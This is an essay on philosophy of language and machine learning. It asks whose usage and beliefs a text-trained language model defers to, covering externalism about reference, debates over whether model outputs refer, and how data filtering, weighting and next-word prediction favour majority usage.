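# Which speakers a text-trained language model defers to

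## What it means for a speaker, or a language model, to defer to others

In the philosophy of language, deference is a speaker's reliance on others for what a word means or for what to believe about the thing it names. Most people can't say exactly what "arthritis", "elm" and "gold" cover, but they can still use the words because other people can. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn words from an enormous collection of text, written mostly by people with no special knowledge of their subject. Developers also sort that text, give some parts more weight than others, and train the model further. The question of whose usage and beliefs the model ends up with is partly philosophical and partly one that experiments can answer.

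### Arthritis, gold and elms

*Individualism and the mental*, by the philosopher Burge (1979), describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it stiffens the joints, comes in several kinds, and is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which is also how dictionaries define it. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

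The patient treats his earlier fear as a mistake instead of replying that he has his own way of using the word. It could only be a mistake if "arthritis", as he used it, already excluded thighs. Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same body, pains and conversations up to that visit, in a community whose doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. There, his complaint about his thigh fits standard usage, and he has no beliefs about arthritis in our sense, because no word he knows means it. Nothing inside him differs between the two situations, so his beliefs differ only because other people, most of whom he has never met, use the word differently.

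A few years earlier Hilary Putnam had described how a community makes this possible. Some people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few can test whether a ring is really gold. The others still need the word "gold", and when in doubt they can go to those few. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on a few to tell what a word applies to. He also used himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same, roughly that of a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet the two words differ in meaning even when such a speaker uses them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a test for this. If he points to an elm and says "This is a beech", his hearers take him to have said something false.

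Many words don't depend on experts in this way. Anyone who knows the word "chair" can recognise a chair. But as work becomes more specialised, more words acquire experts, and "water" did so only with the rise of chemistry. Putnam's and Burge's examples support externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and its community and not only on what the speaker believes. Philosophers dispute whether the examples also show that a speaker must defer to anyone, and Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that Putnam or Burge thought they did.

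### Deferring about words and deferring about facts

The patient in the surgery relies on other people in two ways. Semantic deference is using a word to refer to whatever certain other speakers refer to with it. Epistemic deference is believing what certain others say about a subject. Cappelen and Deutsch describe these as two resolutions a speaker might make. The first is to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use a thing's name, and the second is to treat what the experts say about that thing as very probably true.

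Epistemic deference does not have to involve words. In *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, Thuns (2020) borrows the example of a deer hunter who lets a silent companion choose the path. The hunter trusts the companion's reading of the signs and is not deferring about what any word means.

The two sorts of deference can also have different targets. In Thuns's version of the arthritis case, a patient defers epistemically to her own doctor about whether she has the disease, but semantically to medicine as a whole about what "arthritis" means. If the doctor turned out to be good at spotting arthritis but to have some false beliefs about what it is, she would hardly conclude that she had been talking about whatever he had in mind. She meant the ailment that medicine describes under that name.

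A dialogue that Thuns takes from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield shows why the target of deference has to be so wide. A schoolboy called Alf learned the word "synecdoche" from a teacher. A synecdoche names a whole by one of its parts, as in "all hands on deck", but the teacher uses the word for any metonymy, which names a thing by something connected with it, as in "the crown" for the monarch. Alf tells a linguist that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. She says it is not, and he accepts her correction. If Alf had used the word with his teacher's meaning, his claim would have been about metonymies, the linguist would have denied a different claim, and Alf could have accepted her correction without contradicting what he had said. Nobody would describe the conversation like that, because Alf was talking about synecdoches throughout and changed his mind about them. Thuns concludes that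 the meaning came from the community of experts in rhetoric and only the belief came from the teacher.

The nearest thing a language model has to Alf's teacher is its training text. Here too, what the model's words refer to is a separate question from whose beliefs it repeats. Suppose a model writes that arthritis in the thigh improves with stretching. On one description, "arthritis" refers to inflammation of the joints, as it does for doctors, and the model has repeated a common mistake. On another, the word as the model uses it also covers muscle pain, and the sentence may well be true. Both descriptions fit the same output, so the output alone cannot settle which is right. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text is so diverse, and that this could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They think the same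 is probably true of people, on a smaller scale.

### Where lay and expert usage part

Lay usage is how people without specialist knowledge of a thing use the word for it, and expert usage is how people with that knowledge use the word. When the two differ, the experts are not necessarily right.

A runner who says after a long race that arthritis has settled in his calf muscle is mistaken about a meaning he shares with his doctor. His readiness to accept correction is a sign that they share it. Similarly, Thuns observes that someone who says there are courgettes in the fridge, when there are only cucumbers, has said something false, even if they had those cucumbers in mind. Such speakers want their words to have their public meanings, so deferring to people who know those meanings serves the speakers' own aims.

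"Significant" has both a statistical sense and an ordinary one, and both are legitimate. Statisticians call a result significant when data at least as extreme would be improbable if there were no real effect, and one chance in twenty is a common threshold. In a very large trial, a drug that lowers blood pressure by a trivial amount can have a significant effect in this sense, while in a small trial a large benefit can fail to reach significance. In ordinary talk the word means "important" or "considerable", and a statistician would be wrong to correct a tenant who calls her rent increase significant. The two senses belong to different registers, which are kinds of text defined by their situation of use, such as news, forum discussion or instructions. A language model needs to choose the sense that fits the register, following statisticians when it reports clinical trials and ordinary speakers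 when it reads most newspapers.

Cappelen and Deutsch use tallness as their example of a subject that has no experts and that people discuss without any trouble. The difficulty with "tall" is that whether it applies depends on a comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a babysitter who says that five-year-old Malik is quite tall. He is 130 centimetres tall, and the average for his age is somewhat over a metre. What she says is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-old boys and false if she is comparing him with people in general. A tape measure gives his height, but no specialist can supply the comparison. If a model should follow anyone on "tall", it should follow ordinary speakers and the context of the conversation.

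Of these examples, only "arthritis" clearly calls for deference to experts. "Justice" and "democracy" have their specialists, but the specialists disagree, and each side thinks it is describing the one thing the word stands for. An instruction to follow the experts on justice therefore picks out no particular usage. Words also move from one group to another. Thuns cites two changes that the philosopher Henry Jackman had contrasted. People stopped calling whales fish because of what they discovered about whales, whereas "zipper" turned from a brand name into the general word because users forgot it had been a brand. An error can become a legitimate sense if enough people make it for long enough. A test of whether a model follows laypeople or experts has to use words whose lay use is still an error. Otherwise, a preference for one legitimate sense will look like a failure to defer.

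### Effective deference

Many philosophers hold that semantic deference requires an intention. Saul Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who merely likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition, so his use of it does not refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a requirement of this kind and argue that language models cannot satisfy it. On their account, a model learns correlations between pieces of text, so its only implicit intention, if it has any, is to predict a missing piece.

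Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, since small children refer to things successfully and could not describe any such aim. They leave open whether a model can have even that slight an intention, which might depend on consciousness, a representation of itself, or goals of its own. The two pairs of writers disagree about what it takes to have an intention, so examining more model outputs would not settle the dispute.

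A different notion avoids the problem. Say that a model effectively defers to a group on a term if a change in that group's usage would change the model's usage. This is a claim about cause and effect, and a researcher can test it without taking any view of the model's inner life. She takes a body of text and rewrites the passages in which doctors use "arthritis", so that they apply it to muscle pain as well. She leaves every other passage as it was. Then she trains one model on the original text and a second on the altered text, and puts the same questions to both. Because models choose their words partly at random, she asks each question many times and counts. If *U* is the share of answers that apply the word to muscle pain, then

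*U*(altered text) − *U*(original text)

measures how far the model defers to doctors on "arthritis". The same procedure with forum posts measures how far it defers to laypeople. A model may defer to both, in different degrees, and may do so on one word and not on another. Where training twice costs too much, the researcher can make the change in the prompt, the text that a user gives the finished model, though this tests how the model responds to what is in front of it and not what it took from training.

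Agreement with a group is not evidence of deference to it. A model that describes arthritis as a disease of the joints agrees with doctors, but also with the many laypeople who use the word correctly, so only a case where the two groups use the word differently can show whether the model defers to doctors. A researcher who rewrites one group's text to measure deference must also leave all other text unchanged. If doctors really did change their use of "arthritis", dictionaries and newspapers would follow, and a model that gave doctors no special weight would still adopt the new usage. Because groups differ in size, comparing the effect per passage can also give a different answer from comparing whole groups. For example, rewriting a million forum posts will probably change a model more than rewriting a thousand journal articles.

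Effective deference also differs from semantic deference. Before the doctor corrects him, Burge's patient utters the same sentences in both imagined communities, although, if Burge's argument is right, what he means depends on how his community uses the words. His usage changes only when the correction reaches him. Likewise, a change in medical usage that never enters a model's training text or prompt will not affect what the model writes, whatever one thinks its words refer to.

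Cappelen and Deutsch doubt that any pattern of behaviour could amount to deference in the sense relevant to reference. They imagine an anarchist, Alfred, who refuses on principle to do whatever a theorist proposes as the mark of deferring, yet still refers to the neighbours' noisy baby by her name. The example counts against defining reference in terms of behaviour, but not against measuring whose usage influences whose. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note a proposal close to such a measure, that a model might count as deferring simply because it adjusts its words to the patterns of human usage in its training text. They also call for more sustained experiments on whether models can meet the conditions that Putnam and Kripke set.

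### From text to model

Developers begin by collecting text. Millière and Buckner list encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and much computer code among the usual sources. At this stage, a person's usage counts only if he has written something down and the developers can obtain it, so a rheumatologist who explains arthritis to patients but publishes nothing contributes less than a patient who regularly posts about it.

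Developers next apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which documents enter the training text. If the filter favours prose that resembles an encyclopedia, it will discard more forum posts than journal articles, leaving less lay usage in the text. Developers then use source weighting, which makes some of the remaining sources count for more by repeating them or sampling them more often. This can give a small body of expert writing a larger share of the training than it had of the collection.

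Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The training program supplies the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

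An invented example shows how the earlier steps affect this one. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 passages that say where someone's arthritis is, 900 by laypeople and 100 by clinicians, and 300 of the lay passages put it in a muscle. With no clue to who is writing, the best prediction gives muscles a probability of 30 per cent. If a filter first removes half of the lay passages, regardless of what they say about arthritis, the probability falls to 150 in 550, or about 27 per cent. If the developers also include each clinical passage three times, it falls to 150 in 750, or 20 per cent.

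But text usually contains clues to who is writing, and models use them. A model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would give "muscles" a probability of one in three in the middle of a lay post and almost zero in a clinical note. Neither the filter nor the repetition would change those probabilities. So in this simple picture, filtering and weighting affect a model's usage mainly where the context leaves it unclear who is speaking.

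Post-training uses chosen examples, ratings or written principles to turn the base model into an assistant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it as much the same process as pretraining on more specialised data, sometimes with human feedback on which continuation is correct. That description fits training on example answers, but much of post-training now scores whole answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In either case, the fairly small number of people who write the examples, rate the answers and draft the principles can have a large effect, because they shape the voice in which the model answers by default. For example, physicians may mark down an answer that puts arthritis in the thigh, while lay raters who find it clear and friendly may not.

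Each of these steps lets some group influence the model's usage, and the user's prompt adds another influence after training. There are five competing answers to the question of which group matters most. The first is mainly about what the model's words refer to, and the others are about the usage and beliefs that show in what it writes. The first answer is that the words refer to whatever they refer to in the community that produced the text, including its experts, even where most of the text is mistaken. The second is that the model follows the majority of its training text, which on most subjects means laypeople. The third is that the model follows no fixed group, only whichever speakers the prompt suggests. The fourth is that the people who collect, filter and weight the text determine whom the model follows before pretraining begins. The fifth is that those who train the model afterwards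 have the most influence, through the examples, ratings and principles they choose.

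## The view that a model's words refer to what the experts' words refer to

If externalism about reference is right, a language model might refer to arthritis by the word "arthritis" without having joints or ever meeting a doctor. The model's word might refer to the same condition as the doctors' word even if the model learned it mostly from people who misuse it. Most of the philosophical debate has been about whether a model's words refer to anything at all, but the arguments that they do also bear on whose reference they share.

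### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that produces the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke. They are asking whether the model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

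The reason to think that a model's words, like marks made by ants, do not refer to anything is that its training supplies only strings of symbols, and the shape and order of symbols do not determine what they stand for. A model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges, so it is hard to see what could connect its word "apple" to apples.

Luke's case is a counterexample to the view that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic in 1931. This is all he believes about Peano, and it is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. If the view were right, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke would say something true when he repeated the claim. The claim is false, so his "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and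 Linzen explain this by the word's natural history, the chain of use that leads from Peano through many speakers to the article and then to Luke. For words like "elm", they add Putnam's point that ordinary speakers rely on living experts.

A model given the same article receives the same input as Luke, with the same history. The sceptic treated the training text as bare shapes, but people produced those shapes to refer to things, and that history exists whether or not the reader knows about it. Luke himself is wrong about where his word comes from. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that it appears to, because it converses in ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, a man isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a text screen that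 responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy is human and has thoughts and wishes, so the example will not persuade anyone who doubts that models can refer because they think models have no thoughts or wishes.

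Mandelkern and Linzen do not discuss how much of the training text is correct, but their argument implies that the proportion makes no difference to reference. Everything Luke had read about Peano was wrong, but it was still about Peano, and the same would be true of a thousand more articles with the same mistake. Likewise, if the passages that put arthritis in a muscle rise from 300 to 800 in the invented collection of 1,000, a model trained on it will make that mistake far more often. Its word "arthritis" will still refer to the disease of the joints, provided that the passages come from a community in which the word refers to that disease. Counting the passages shows what people believe about arthritis, but on this view those beliefs do not determine what the word refers to.

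This reasoning assumes that the word has a single history, but a model may belong to many speech communities, as Mandelkern and Linzen grant in a footnote. That could leave a word's reference indeterminate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, for example, that "boot" means footwear in Canada and can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. A model's training text contains both uses, so if the model writes "There is something in the boot" with nothing to indicate the country, the word's history does not determine which meaning applies.

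One possible solution comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model learned under that name, then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. The dominant source is therefore the wrong referent here, and the conversation has to settle which Muhammad is meant. "Arthritis" is easier than "boot" or "Muhammad", because the patient and his doctor share one use of the word and disagree only about what it covers.

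### Chatbots and base models

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that chatbots could share our concepts but base models could not, because what a system can represent depends on what it is for. A chatbot that advises patients must track rashes and headaches to do its job well, so some of its internal states can have the function of carrying information about them. A base model only has to continue a text. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) explains Butlin's reasoning that this task concerns probabilities among words, not features of the world.

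Butlin held that once a chatbot has concepts, it can come to share ours through language, as people do. Søgaard (2025) goes through the three mechanisms in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. First, the chatbot must be disposed to stop applying a concept to things that experts exclude from it. Second, it must treat its own uses of a word and people's uses of it as referring to the same thing. Third, it must rely on what people tell it to keep track of the world. A chatbot that changes how it uses "eczema" after a dermatologist corrects it meets the first requirement.

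Søgaard replies that base models pass it too, if "experts" includes the people who wrote the training text, since training also moves a model away from uses that those people avoid. But this definition no longer distinguishes experts from everyone else who writes. A model that follows writers in general will follow the forum posts as well as the rheumatologists, and it may follow the posts more where there are more of them.

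Søgaard also objects that Butlin's view could treat identical models differently. If a base model were so good at dialogue that further training changed none of its parameters, the resulting chatbot would understand language and the original would not. The same would be true of their copies, which Søgaard finds absurd. An externalist cannot object just because the models are identical, since Burge's two patients are also identical on the inside and still mean different things by "arthritis". But the patients live in communities that use the word differently, whereas Søgaard's two models learned from the same text and differ only in a stage of training that had no effect, and it is hard to see how that could matter.

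Grindrod adds that pretraining accounts for most of what makes models impressive, and that it would be odd if a comparatively minor later stage determined whether their words mean anything. He reports that Butlin has since modified his position.

Grindrod's own proposal draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named, can recognise it, and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers use the name with information that producers have handed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a model qualifies as a consumer because it has taken in the information associated with a great many names and can answer flexibly from it, but that it never qualifies as a producer. On this view, a model is in roughly the same position as Luke with respect to Peano, and depending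 on other speakers is a normal way to have a word. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Luke meets Kripke's condition for picking up a name, and he does so without thinking about it. If a model cannot have the intention Kripke requires, the chain leading back to Peano ends at the training text and does not reach the model's words.

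Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that models have no mental states in our sense but argues that their names refer to the same things as ours. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, because people are free to pick up a name and use it for something else, such as a pet aardvark they call Napoleon. Developers, however, build a model to apply words as its training texts do, and in Koch's view this design ensures the continuity that intentions ensure in people.

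Mitchell Green objected that models and people learn words in very different ways and do different things with them. For example, a model that has never seen a beach ball cannot look at one and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that the argument requires a model to continue our practices with names, by whatever mechanism, and that people can also refer to things they could not recognise.

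Koch also says that a model cannot use a name with the intention of referring to anything new, which makes its design sound more rigid than it is. If a user explains that his aardvark is called Napoleon, he will get answers about the aardvark. This is consistent with Koch's account, because the model is continuing the user's practice and a person's intention still lies behind the name. But it shows that "continue the practice" can mean more than one thing. Where the text or the conversation offers two practices, as with "boot", the design does not determine which one the model should continue. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's account altogether, denying that a model's names join human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

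Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a speaker needs intentions for much more than borrowing a name. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false, although it would be true on her hearers' interpretation. Her intention therefore helps determine what her word meant, even when the context suggests another meaning.

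They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. The attitudes this requires can be implicit, and even a child can have them, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot. This is because its tokens often do not match units of meaning, it is trained only to predict, and the same architecture can process protein sequences or brain scans with nothing inside it to indicate which it has received. They conclude that the model's outputs are meaningless. Readers supply what they call an ersatz meaning, much as a walker might read a sentence in an ant's trail while knowing that nobody wrote it.

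Their claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way in both senses is the weakest part of this case. It is true of the vector, or list of numbers, that first represents the token. But as Grindrod explains, transformer models, which include all the leading chatbots, then recompute that vector from the surrounding words. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers gets different numbers from "bank" in a sentence about loans, so the model does separate the two senses when the text provides enough context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that two different vectors are still not two intentions, and that nothing in either vector makes it stand for an animal. But that reply leaves open whether the history of the word could supply what the vector lacks, as Mandelkern and Linzen maintain. So the case depends on the premise that meaning needs a speaker's intention, and facts about tokens and vectors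 do little to support that premise.

If the premise is right, a model's "arthritis" strictly refers to nothing, so the question of whose reference it shares has no answer. Little would change for a reader who takes the output as English, because she will give "arthritis" its public meaning. A sentence that puts the disease in the thigh will mislead her as much as if a person had written it.

### Water and oxygen

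The objection about intentions concerns whether a model can take up a word's history. In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag asked whether that history would be enough even if a model could take it up.

Mandelkern and Linzen had used another of Putnam's examples, a distant planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ, and ours referred to H₂O even before anyone knew any chemistry. The difference seems to come from which liquid was present in the history of each word. Ostertag grants that this explains why our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but asks why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

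The question depends on Peter Lipton's account of explanation, on which we explain why one thing happened instead of another by finding a difference between them. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, his untreated syphilis explains the contrast, because they never had syphilis. But there is no similar difference between H₂O and oxygen. Wherever people said "water" in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was also there as part of it. The history of the word therefore includes both, and that history alone gives no reason to prefer one.

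Ostertag tries several versions of the idea that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also ask for a glass of water, which is never pure H₂O. Ordinary speakers would therefore have to defer only to chemists' scientific usage, and we would need to explain how they manage to do that. Scientific usage also varies. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a reaction will accept any normal mixture of isotopes, but in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, the same request means something else.

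Ostertag's argument succeeds against the claim that history fixes reference without anyone's thoughts. But the argument applies equally to human speakers, and people do refer to water and not to oxygen, so something besides history must help fix reference. For models, it matters whether this addition is needed every time a word is used or only when the word is introduced. Perhaps the people who first used the word "water" meant the liquid, and everyone since has inherited that reference. Grindrod observes, following the philosopher Emma Borg, that intentions may be necessary to set up a convention without being necessary each time someone follows it. A model could then inherit a reference that human intentions had already made precise. Ostertag does not exclude this. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if deference were not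 essential to reference, but he doubts that either is the case.

### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch argue that deference is not essential, and that a layperson can mean arthritis by "arthritis" without deferring to experts. People fail to defer in many ways. Some mistake a religious guru for an expert, yet they still mean arthritis when they ask him about it. Sometimes there are no experts. Cappelen says he was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the rest of us would still have used "quotation" to refer to quotation. Other people know who the experts are but refuse to defer, perhaps because they regard expertise as an instrument of oppression.

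Their counterexample to Kripke's condition is Alfred the anarchist, who has read Kripke and trained himself not to form the required intention to use a name with the same reference as the person he learned it from. Yet when he complains that Alpha screams too much, he is still talking about the neighbours' baby, who has that name.

It is also hard to say which experts people are supposed to defer to. Cappelen and Deutsch consider three candidates. Object-level experts know about arthritis, but some of them speak only Mandarin and have never heard the English word, so it would be strange if they fixed its meaning. Metalinguistic experts, such as linguists, may know the word's origin and grammar but understand the disease no better than anyone else. The third candidate is a hybrid of the two, an ordinary English-speaking doctor. But a world authority on arthritis might have learned English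 late and think that the word covers other ailments too. Even doctors who are native speakers might use a Latin term among themselves and be careless with the English one. To exclude such people, one has to define the experts as those who use the word correctly, but then the experts' use can't be what makes a use correct.

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, a model's "arthritis" can still refer to what the doctors' word refers to. Doctors, patients and model would all get the reference from a practice they share, rather than the model getting it by deferring to the doctors.

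Their argument removes one objection to the claim that a model's words refer, but it does not show that they do. Alfred does not intend to defer, but he has other intentions, such as to complain about a particular baby he can hear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider intentions of this second kind necessary for reference, so Alfred's case does not count against their view. Cappelen and Deutsch attribute shared reference to causal relations among speakers, but decline to say exactly which relations count. An ant's trail has causes too, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that not every effect represents its cause. A defender of the model still has to say what the model has in common with Luke that the ants lack. Koch answers that the model is designed to continue our use of names, and Grindrod answers that it stores information passed down from producers. Both are reasonable extensions of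 externalism, but neither follows from the fact that Alfred can refer to the baby without deferring to anyone.

### Who has authority over a word

Putnam's experts have authority over a word because of what they know. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology*, argues that such authority often has a different source. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import tax, although botanists class them as fruit. Tax officials had to apply the ruling, and importers who ignored it faced penalties. The legal word "fruit" would still have excluded tomatoes if dozens of better-informed lawyers had publicly argued for the opposite view, or if bribes had swayed the judges, because speakers here defer to an office, whether or not its holders know best.

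This example is convincing, and it is a problem for the idea that a model should simply follow the experts. A customs form and a botany exam require different answers about tomatoes. Neither the court nor botanists have authority over the other's question, so the model has to identify which kind of question it has received.

Engelhardt also claims that, on nearly all words, less powerful groups defer to more powerful ones. He reasons that speakers systematically defer to a group on a word if the community's norms make it appropriate for members of that group to correct outsiders. He cites "mansplaining", in which a man talks to a woman as if he knew more about a subject than she does when he knows less. One of his examples is men who correct female gynaecologists about the word "vulva". But these men are wrong about the word, and they would have been right if deference to them had fixed its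 meaning. Engelhardt does say that his condition applies only where no other norm overrides it, and the norm of trusting doctors on anatomy may override it here. His claim is more plausible for words such as "race", where social power has more influence on whose account people accept.

Cappelen and Deutsch would resist even that conclusion, because they think people can defer to the wrong authorities on an enormous scale without any change in meaning. They suspect that gurus and charlatans already have more followers than real experts do. The dispute matters for a model because its words have whatever reference the community gave them, and the argument from natural history doesn't guarantee that the community listened to the people who knew most.

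### When a mistake becomes the meaning

"Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. European travellers, including Marco Polo, misunderstood the name and applied it to the island. They were trying to use it as the local people did, so they satisfied Kripke's condition, and an unbroken chain of use led back to the mainland. Yet the name now refers to the island. Evans presented this as a problem for Kripke, and it is equally a problem for the view that a model's words refer to whatever their history leads back to.

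Kripke answered that speakers now intend to refer to the island and that this intention overrides the distant link to the older usage, though he admitted that a precise account would take more work. Cappelen and Deutsch are doubtful, partly because the travellers never decided to give the name a new use. They also recall another of Kripke's cases, in which a woman who mistakes Jones for Smith says "Smith is smoking a pipe". She wants to talk about Jones, the man she can see, but "Smith" still refers to Smith. One speaker's confusion does not change what a word refers to. A change presumably takes many speakers and a long time.

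Nobody in this debate says how many speakers must use a word differently, or for how long, before its reference changes. Comparing "Madagascar" with "arthritis" suggests some of what matters. Most Europeans who used the name "Madagascar" had no dealings with people who used it for the mainland, so nobody corrected them. They also went on to visit and map the island, and so came to associate the name with facts about the island. In Evans's terms, the producers had changed. By contrast, people who say they have arthritis in the thigh meet doctors who correct them. They usually accept the correction, and doctors go on using the word for inflamed joints. If doctors stopped correcting people, and patients stopped caring what rheumatologists meant by the word, the wider use would in time become a proper sense of it.

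The share of the text that uses a word in a certain way therefore has some bearing on what the word refers to, but less than its size suggests. A large majority can go on misusing a word without changing what it refers to, as long as its members would accept correction. If a million posts said that people can have arthritis in their muscles, that would be a reason to ask whether the word's reference was changing, but answering the question would require looking at what happens when somebody objects.

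Changes of this kind also add to the indeterminacy that Mandelkern and Linzen accept, because a model's training text can include writing from before and after a change. "Awful" once described what inspires awe, and a model trained on both seventeenth-century sermons and modern restaurant reviews has learned two uses of it. Models might even help to bring about such changes. Consumers in Evans's scheme only pass on what producers supply, but Grindrod thinks they may sometimes affect a practice. If a great many people learned "arthritis" from chatbots that applied it to muscles, and doctors could no longer correct them, the chatbots would have helped change the word's meaning.

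### What follows for whose beliefs a model repeats

Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about him. Similarly, a model's "arthritis" may refer to the same disease as a rheumatologist's, even in a sentence no rheumatologist would write. If externalism applies to models, a sentence that says someone has arthritis in the thigh is a false statement about a disease of the joints, not a true one about some broader condition that laypeople have in mind. That would be a reason to check a model's answers against the expert's standard, at least for words on which laypeople accept correction.

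This view leaves open how often the model will meet the experts' standard. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model could be totally incompetent about a subject and still refer to the things in it. A model that learned about arthritis from medical journals and one that learned about it from forum posts could use words with the same reference, yet give advice that differed on almost every point. Søgaard describes an extreme case, a model that has read an enormous amount of text and learned only that a full stop is often followed by a capital letter. It has had the same contact with human writers as a good model. If such contact were enough for understanding, this model would understand language too, which Søgaard thinks is far too permissive. Mandelkern and Linzen make a claim only about reference, so they need not accept that conclusion, but the example shows how little can be inferred about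 a model's performance from the fact that its words refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related complaint, that externalism does not explain what internal organisation would allow an inherited reference to guide a model's behaviour.

Reference can also change while behaviour stays the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the sentences English speakers write but means different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would probably end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, and would give the same answers. An externalist can say that the two models' words refer to different things, just as "water" does on Putnam's two planets. But that difference could not explain anything either model writes. To explain why a model writes that arthritis can occur in the thigh, one has to look at which sentences were in its training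 data and how often they appeared.

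## The view that a model follows the majority of its training text

The simplest account of how training sentences shape a model is that it repeats what most of them say. Laypeople have probably written far more about arthritis than rheumatologists have, so on this view a model will use the word "arthritis" as laypeople do, including their mistakes. The argument for this view is based on how pretraining penalises a model's predictions.

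### What next-word prediction favours

Let *x* be the text so far and *y* a word that might come next. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be how often *y* follows *x* in the training text, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives it. The average pretraining penalty after *x* is then

−Σ_y *p*(*y*|*x*) log *q*(*y*|*x*).

Any mismatch between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text increases the average training loss by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With enough text, enough capacity and successful training, the model should therefore end up close to those frequencies.

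Those frequencies combine the habits of different groups. Let *P*(*s*|*x*) be the probability that source *s* wrote *x*, and *p*_s(*y*|*x*) how often that source continues *x* with *y*. The best possible prediction is then

*q*(*y*|*x*) = Σ_s *P*(*s*|*x*) *p*_s(*y*|*x*).

The model's prediction is a sum of the sources' predictions, each weighted by the probability that the source is the writer. When *x* contains no clue to its writer, that probability is the source's share of the relevant text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives a special case in which several experts contribute equally and the trained model's predictions are the plain average of theirs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) contains a sum of the same form, with hidden concepts in place of groups of writers.

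The formula doesn't depend on what a writer knows. It also gives more weight to people who write more, so someone who posts ten thousand times on a topic has a hundred times the combined weight of a hundred people who post once each.

In the invented collection of 1,000 passages, only a third of the lay writers put arthritis in a muscle. A starker example makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that laypeople wrote 90 per cent of the documents containing the word "arthritis" and that all of them apply it to muscle pain. Specialists wrote the other 10 per cent, and none of them do. If nothing in the text so far indicates who is writing, the probability that the writer will apply the word to muscle pain is

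0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

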